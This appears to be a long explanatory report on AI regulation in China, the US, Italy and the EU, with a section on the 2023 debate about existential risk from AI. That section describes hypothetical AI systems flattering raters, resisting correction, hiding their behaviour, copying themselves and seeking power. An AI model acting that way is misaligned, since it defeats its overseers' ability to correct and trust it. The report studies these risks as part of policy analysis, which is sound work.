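| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to improve it |
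| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to make it more accurate |
| After banned output | Retrain the model within three months | Stop the output and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, possible termination | No fines of its own, possible suspension |

No developer could have met the draft's standard for accuracy, because even a good language model sometimes produces false statements. Developers also could not have guaranteed that billions of pages of training text were true.

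PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) attributes the changes to public feedback and a wish to encourage innovation, and notes that the final version added articles promoting the technology. The CAC published the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final text, including the ministries for science and industry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. These bodies have an interest in the industry's growth and probably pushed for the softer wording. The political limits remained. Both versions require output to reflect "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state.

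### Companion services

The CAC published draft rules for humanlike AI services on 27 December 2025. Jia and Long (2026) write in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that press reports of extreme incidents involving such services had made regulation more urgent. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. The details below come from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of all 32 articles.

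The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer-service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they don't do this. Providers may not aim to replace a user's social life or create dependence. They must remind users that they are talking to a machine and, after two hours of continuous use, prompt them to watch the time. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation. A commentary on the University of Cologne's blog calls this a ban on "dark patterns", the design tricks that keep people from quitting.

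Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers need a user's separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from chats. They must submit a safety assessment when they launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists before they list the app.

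Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the final rules with the draft and finds them softer on industry but stricter on children. The draft covered almost any humanlike AI and required a human to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. The final rules instead require the provider to give "necessary" help and promptly message the user's guardian or emergency contact. This is far cheaper for an app with millions of users, but it may be worse for the person in danger, who might have been talking to a chatbot to avoid telling their family. The provider must also monitor very private conversations to notice the danger. It is supposed to respect privacy as it does so, but the rules don't specify how.

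Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules use too crude a standard to identify vulnerable people. They would also consider a user's mental condition, so that a severely depressed adult could qualify for special protection. They also want separate duties for companies that serve users directly and those that serve them indirectly, since a firm that only supplies a model may never see the conversations.

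In early April, ten other agencies issued rules that require companies, universities and institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, with a second review by experts for certain high-risk work. The CAC also published draft rules on "digital humans", according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Censorship or consumer protection

Foreign accounts tend to describe these rules either as an extension of China's censorship system to a new medium or as protections against specific harms to users that China adopted earlier than most democracies did.

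Much in the texts supports the first reading. Providers must file if their service can influence opinion or mobilise people, a test that reflects concern about social stability. The generative AI rules do not cover a firm's internal hiring model, which can ruin an applicant's prospects, because the public does not use it. China's 2021 privacy law does, though, let people refuse important decisions made by software alone, much like Article 22 of the GDPR. The companion rules' list of banned content starts with material that endangers national security or incites subversion, and includes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past.

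But censorship cannot explain the rules on couriers' pay, price discrimination, two-hour reminders or deleting chat records. TC260's list of 31 risks also goes beyond censorship. Eight concern political and other banned content, nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers. The minimum number of test questions works out at 400 for the first group and 450 for discrimination.

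Some provisions serve both purposes. Identity checks let a provider keep children away from virtual partners, but they also make it harder for adults to speak anonymously. The two readings are therefore compatible, and each is wrong only if taken as a complete explanation. The main weakness of the consumer-protection reading is that these rules protect users from companies but give them almost no recourse against the state. A user can complain to the provider about a chatbot that encourages dependence, but has no right to an answer that the censorship rules forbid.

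Industrial policy shapes all of these rules. Dong and Wang point out that in 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster development of companion-type AI applications. A few months later, the CAC began to restrict the same products. The final companion rules encourage the use of these products in childcare and elder care. Officials seem to want the industry to grow without the features most likely to cause a scandal.

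### Severe risks

Official concern about catastrophe is more recent and has mostly produced non-binding guidance. TC260 has published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to Do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the second edition about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Party's usual focus on information content. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, describing AI as beginning to improve itself and calling for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

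In July 2026, President Xi Jinping similarly urged constant refinement of "measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that warns of extinction from AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors that view. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. China's legislature has ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

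None of the six measures in the table sets a compute threshold or requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The CAC could change this without a new law, because companies already send it assessments of their own risks. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, suggested that regulators could ask for such tests in the filing.

### Whether a comprehensive law is coming

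The government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, and groups of scholars soon began publishing their own drafts. Later legislative plans used vaguer wording, which some observers took as a retreat. Zhang Linghan, who led one of those drafts, argued in 2025 that the approach was "evolving, not stalling", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* paraphrased her. She expected officials to add AI provisions to many existing laws before writing a separate one.

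Signals about a comprehensive AI law were contradictory at first in 2026. In March the legislature promised only to "strengthen research" on the subject (China Daily, *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation*, 2026). In April two articles in state media said conditions for a single law were "not ripe" because a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In May the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation, while the legislature's plan said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed (Li, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

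A law therefore looks more likely than it did at the start of the year, though none of these statements commits anyone to a date. It would probably supplement the existing rules. In the same speech, Wang promised further legislation on data, computing power and particular uses of AI, and scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to ministries.

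A statute could also carry heavier penalties. Since 2021 the State Council has capped the fines that ministries can create on their own at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and does harm. The companion rules set their fines at those limits. Such fines are trivial for a large platform, so for now the main threat to it is an order to suspend the service. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the scholars who defended the step-by-step method, wants to move the filing and assessment rules into higher-level law to give them more force.

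## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and the argument about existential risk

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its launch post described the chatbot as a free research preview meant to gather feedback (OpenAI, 2022). The company later told an Italian court that it had not expected the chatbot to be so popular, according to a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). OpenAI began selling subscriptions two months after the launch, and by November 2023 it reported about 100 million weekly users.

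Anyone with a web browser, including a legislator, could ask ChatGPT for a speech or a computer program and judge the result, whereas people rarely see the software that scores their loan applications or benefits claims. The model behind ChatGPT was also general-purpose, so it was hard to classify under laws that sort AI by use. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic (a company founded by former OpenAI staff) launched rival chatbots within four months. Some researchers thought the companies were racing without supervision.

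### Two open statements and a request to Congress

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It asked AI companies to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter complained of an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems (quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). It argued that a pause was feasible because society had already halted other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, but no leading company paused.

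The second statement was a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to overcome this and open up discussion. It proposed no policy, which probably made it easier to sign.

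The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, neither of whom had signed the pause letter, also signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post from the day the statement was released, adds Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that Meta was absent.

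Two weeks earlier, on 16 May, Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. He proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. In July Amodei warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks.

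### The argument, premise by premise

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI leads to human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Years before ChatGPT, philosophers and computer scientists had developed the main argument that AI poses this risk. The argument has four premises, none of which requires machines to be conscious or to hate people.

The argument starts with the possibility that developers may build systems that outperform people in most fields, including science, persuasion and hacking. AI systems that do most research would also improve AI, which could speed up progress further. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about the argument that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about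 an even chance of being broadly correct.

AI systems may also pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Developers train a modern model to score well on a measure that only approximates what they want, rather than writing its goals line by line. For example, a model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter the raters, because flattery can score better than the truth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More capable systems are better at finding such shortcuts.

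A capable system may then resist correction. It will achieve less of its goal, whatever that is, if somebody switches it off or retrains it for another one. A system that plans well could work this out and hide its behaviour or copy itself to other computers. It might also try to acquire money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. Engineers can usually fix faults in ordinary software because the software does not interfere with the repair.

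The last premise is that competition discourages caution. Suppose, using invented figures, that two firms can each test a new model for six months or release it immediately. If both make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one tests, it earns 20 and its rival earns 80. Each firm therefore does better by skipping the tests, earning 80 instead of 50 if its rival tests and 50 instead of 20 if its rival doesn't. But if both skip them, neither earns more than if both had tested, and everybody else faces more risk. This is how a chief executive could sincerely ask for a law that binds his own company, provided that it also binds its competitors.

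The argument also needs people to fail to stop the system. Someone might give a 70% chance to superhuman ability, 50% to unintended goals if that happens, 30% to resistance if both happen, and 50% to people then losing control for good:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0525, or about 5%

Competition is not a separate factor here because it raises the other factors. A sceptic who gives each step a 10% probability gets 0.01%, about 500 times less. Because the probabilities are multiplied, moderate disagreements about each step can produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion.

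### What AI researchers thought

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023. They invited researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with three versions of the question that went to different people:

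| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

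The median in the second row is twice that in the first, though it ought to be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions of the question at random, so the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. The survey report also cites an experiment in which different wordings changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk by a factor of nearly a million.

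People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer the survey, and expertise in AI does not make anyone a good forecaster. The survey is good evidence that a large share of researchers took the risk seriously in 2023, but it does little to establish how large the risk is.

A similar survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, had the same medians of 5% and 10% on the two questions that both surveys asked. But respondents in 2022 had given machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, 13 years later than in the new survey. ChatGPT and its rivals seem to have convinced researchers that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous.

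Respondents also disagreed about what to do. About 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

### The objections

Many researchers considered the argument speculative. In the same survey, 55% of those asked said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would make AI safe as they developed it, as they had with aircraft.

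Those who worry about extinction reply that nobody can observe it in advance, so a government that waits for direct proof will always act too late. This is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma. The reply is sound, but it would equally justify precautions against any disaster that somebody can imagine. It is more useful to check each premise of the case for extinction risk separately, because some of them can be tested against evidence.

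The premise about ability has gained the most support. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI had done both by the end of 2026. The security incidents that AI agents caused that year are relevant to whether AI systems pursue unintended goals and resist correction. Researchers had been least sure about this kind of behaviour. Of 11 traits that AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. The companies' failure to pause in 2023 fits the premise about competition, although a company that thought its models were safe would have done the same. There is no direct evidence that people would permanently lose control, and there could hardly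 be any before it happened.

A second group of critics thought that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and several colleagues answered the pause letter within days. They pointed to exploited workers, the use of people's data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies.

People do seem able to worry about both kinds of harm. Among respondents to the 2023 survey, 86% thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said so of AI worsening economic inequality. But governments have limited money and legislative time, as New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows. A rule that applies only to the largest models would also not have covered COMPAS or the Dutch benefits model. The critics therefore had a stronger point about laws than about people's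 attention, though some measures, such as outside testing, can address both.

Other critics suspected the companies' motives. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued that large firms were encouraging fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors. Such rules could plausibly have that effect, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million licence would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $10 million.

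Hinton and Bengio had no AI company to protect, however, and a compute threshold can exempt small developers. Both sides also had commercial interests. Licensing might have ended Meta's practice of letting outsiders download its models. A company's motives do not determine whether its argument is correct, but they are a good reason to examine the details of the rules it proposes, particularly licences, which can keep rivals out in a way that a duty to report test results does not.

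### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western government body to act against ChatGPT, and its concern was privacy rather than existential risk. On 20 March 2023 a fault allowed some users to see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while it investigated.

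*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the findings of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for using it to train its models. It also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about real people and had no age check, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The Garante could act within days without a new AI law because it used the GDPR, the privacy law that already applied to automated decisions.

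The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023) set conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain its data processing before users signed up, and stop citing its contract with users as the basis for training on their data. It could instead rely on consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its interests against people's rights. People could ask OpenAI to correct false statements about them, or to erase the data if correction was technically impossible. A public information campaign and a full age-verification system had later deadlines.

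ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported that the regulator welcomed OpenAI's changes but continued its inquiry. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million.

The Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, about three years after the emergency order that had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when the investigation began, but Ireland's regulator recognised its Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The court held that Italy should then have passed the case to Ireland. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine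 and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI that any European authority had made.

### What the block did to programmers' output

The block also gave economists a natural experiment, since Italian programmers suddenly lost a tool that their neighbours kept. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The paper, released within three weeks of the block, reported that the Italian users' output had fallen by around 50%.

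The figure covered only releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a given day about 2.4% of these users made a release, and in Italy the share dropped by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

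The same economists replaced that paper a year later with a larger one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

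If the share of programmers active each day rose by one point in Italy and by two points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the block would be −1 point. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that, without the block, the share would have changed by the same amount in Italy as in its neighbours. The economists repeated the calculation for a week before the block and for the week before Easter in 2022, and found no similar effect.

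Overall, the block had no statistically significant effect on output. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the share of users who produced something on a given day, from a base of 23%. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so a large loss is unlikely.

Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days, though the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced programmers closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty code whose errors they could not spot, but acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have distracted them.

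The 2024 paper measured experience crudely, counting anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced. Many Italians also got around the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped, and GitHub's own AI coding assistant remained available. The study therefore shows that a brief, incomplete block of one chatbot in 2023 did little damage to programming. It doesn't show how much damage a long or well-enforced ban would do, particularly now that AI writes far better code.

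### The White House pledges and Executive Order 14110

The United States had no general privacy law to use as Italy had, and President Biden's administration began with voluntary commitments from companies. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made these commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, and eight more joined in September. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

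Most of these pledges applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The pledges were nonbinding and carried no penalties of their own, though the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain opened an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Much of the order directed federal agencies to write guidance on subjects from discrimination to jobs, but Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties on companies.

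The order's duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples were models that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. The last example put part of the argument that AI poses an existential risk into an American legal text. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

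Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise test, the order used these thresholds:

| | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with very fast connections between machines |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A cluster at the threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity, or 29 days at 40% of capacity. The rule for clusters therefore let the government find out who could train such a model before anyone had done so. No model on the market at the time was known to have passed 10^26 operations.

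Developers had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who obtains a copy can run), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

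The test results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Section 4.2 was much weaker than the licence Altman had proposed because it did not require permission to train or release a model. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run.

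The legal basis for these duties was the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. It lets a president demand information from companies to administer the Act or to study an industry's capabilities. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden stretched this power too far. In her view, Congress meant the Act for producing and stockpiling goods in a real crisis, and reports on how a model behaves in tests serve neither purpose.

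The order can be defended under the Act's definition of national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, "whether physical or cyber-based". Reports on a model's ability to attack computer networks fit that definition quite well. It is harder to connect the Act with some of the order's broader aims, such as preventing bias and job losses, which Mehra also criticises. Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for a separate plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

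President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before any court had ruled on the dispute over the Defense Production Act. He could withdraw the reporting duties without a vote in Congress because they rested on an executive order, not a new statute.

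## 2021 to 2026: the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal dealt mainly with software that helps make decisions about people, such as hiring tools and benefit checks, and with AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 9 December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages.

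The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. No single leader can withdraw it the way Trump withdrew Biden's order. Parliament and the Council must approve any major change, and they made their first in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text of the Act with the changes marked.

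### Does the Act apply?

A company first has to determine whether its product counts as an AI system under the Act. The definition, which is close to the OECD's, requires the software to infer how to produce its output. The Commission's guidelines exclude basic data processing and very simple predictions, such as forecasting next week's sales from a past average. The vendor of a crude scoring formula might therefore argue that the Act does not cover the formula, even if the score matters a great deal to the people it ranks.

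The next item on the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* is the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Most of the later answers depend on this purpose.

The Act covers any provider that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based, and foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. Some scholars expect this reach to spread EU rules abroad, which they call the Brussels effect. The Act does not cover military or national security systems, systems built only for scientific research, or people who use AI privately. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the disclosure duties.

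### Is the practice banned?

Article 5 bans ten practices, most of them with limits:

| Banned practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into bad decisions | The harm must be significant |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The harm must be significant |
| Social scoring | Covers only bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting |
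| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases from internet or CCTV images | Covers only untargeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Deducing race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Sorting lawfully acquired data sets is legal |
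| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three exceptions |
| Making realistic sexual images of identifiable people | Legal with the person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Police work and safety testing can be exempt |

Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of trafficking or abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first pass a law that allows this. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results.

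The bans have limits. A score like COMPAS, for example, would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned, because it uses a defendant's criminal record as well as personal traits.

### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of what people use it for. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that looks for tumours on scans would usually qualify. A feature that only makes a product more convenient would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

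Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Essential services include welfare benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, so that area would cover the Dutch childcare benefits model.

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk because it does one of four modest jobs:

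- a narrow procedural task, such as turning application forms into a table;
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- spotting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the person's judgement;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to systems that use personal data to evaluate people (profiling), such as tools that score borrowers.

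The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but before selling the system it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. New York's hiring law has no such requirement, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The EU register only partly solves this problem, because a company that thinks its product isn't AI, or isn't on the list, does not have to register anything.

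The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with examples, by 2 February 2026. It was still consulting on a draft in July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Suppose a software firm wants to sell banks a tool that scores loan applicants. Once the rules apply, it will have to take these steps before the first sale:

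1. Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduce them. It must test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
2. Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for bias.
3. Write technical documentation and make the tool keep automatic logs.
4. Give the bank instructions that state the tool's accuracy, its limits and the known risks.
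5. Design the tool so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it.
6. Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, reliability and security against attack.
7. Set up a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures covering design, testing, data and communication with regulators.
8. Complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, attach the CE mark (the EU's general sign of product conformity) and register the tool.

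The firm must keep the documents for ten years. After the sale, it has to monitor how the tool performs, correct or recall it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit and hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that product law already prescribes. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but for now a lender has to rely on the vendor's own documents, backed by the threat of an inspection.

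The requirements also contain few numbers. The data must be "sufficiently representative", accuracy must be "appropriate", and any remaining risk must be "acceptable". Providers must look for bias, but the Act does not specify which of the definitions of fairness that conflicted in the COMPAS case they should use. A credit vendor could show that its scores are calibrated and ignore the gap in false alarms between groups, and no one could prove it wrong from the Act's text alone. The legislators left such details to technical standards, so the late arrival of those standards caused a lot of trouble.

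### What the deployer must do

The bank has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, the data must suit the purpose. If it sees a risk, it must suspend the tool and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. An employer must also inform its workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. People who receive a significant decision based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the part the system played. Unlike the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision was not fully automated.

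A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on all of a provider's duties.

Under Article 27, some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment describes:

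- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
- which groups of people it will affect and what harm they could suffer;
- who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Amnesty International had asked for a compulsory assessment after the Dutch scandal, and this article would have required the tax authority to consider how its model might affect foreign parents. But a deployer only has to send the results to the regulator and does not need approval, so an assessment that predicts serious harm does not by itself prevent the system from being used. Private employers, whose tools can also do a lot of damage, do not have to carry out an assessment.

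### Do disclosure duties apply?

Article 50 covers many systems that are not high-risk:

| Who | When | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The system talks to people | Let them know it is AI, unless that is obvious |
| Provider | The system generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a form that software can detect |
| Deployer | The system reads emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Inform the people exposed to it |
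| Deployer | It publishes a deepfake | Disclose this, with a lighter duty for art and satire |
| Deployer | It publishes AI-written text to inform people about public affairs | Disclose this, unless a person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The last exception will cover most newspapers. As in China, generated files need a hidden mark, but Article 50 doesn't require social media platforms to look for it, so fewer people are likely to learn that a file is AI-generated.

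### Why legislators added general-purpose models

A law that classifies AI by purpose is hard to apply to a model that can be used for many purposes. If a vendor builds its credit tool on someone else's language model, only the model's developer can document how the model was trained or fix a fault inside it. Some dangers also come from the model's own abilities, regardless of which product uses it.

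Member states had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, and the Council adopted its version on 6 December 2022, six days after the chatbot's release. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November because they wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany also wanted to protect two promising young developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The compromise was a short list of duties for all general-purpose models and a longer list for the most capable ones.

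The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Every provider must keep technical documentation that includes energy use, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights and design, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

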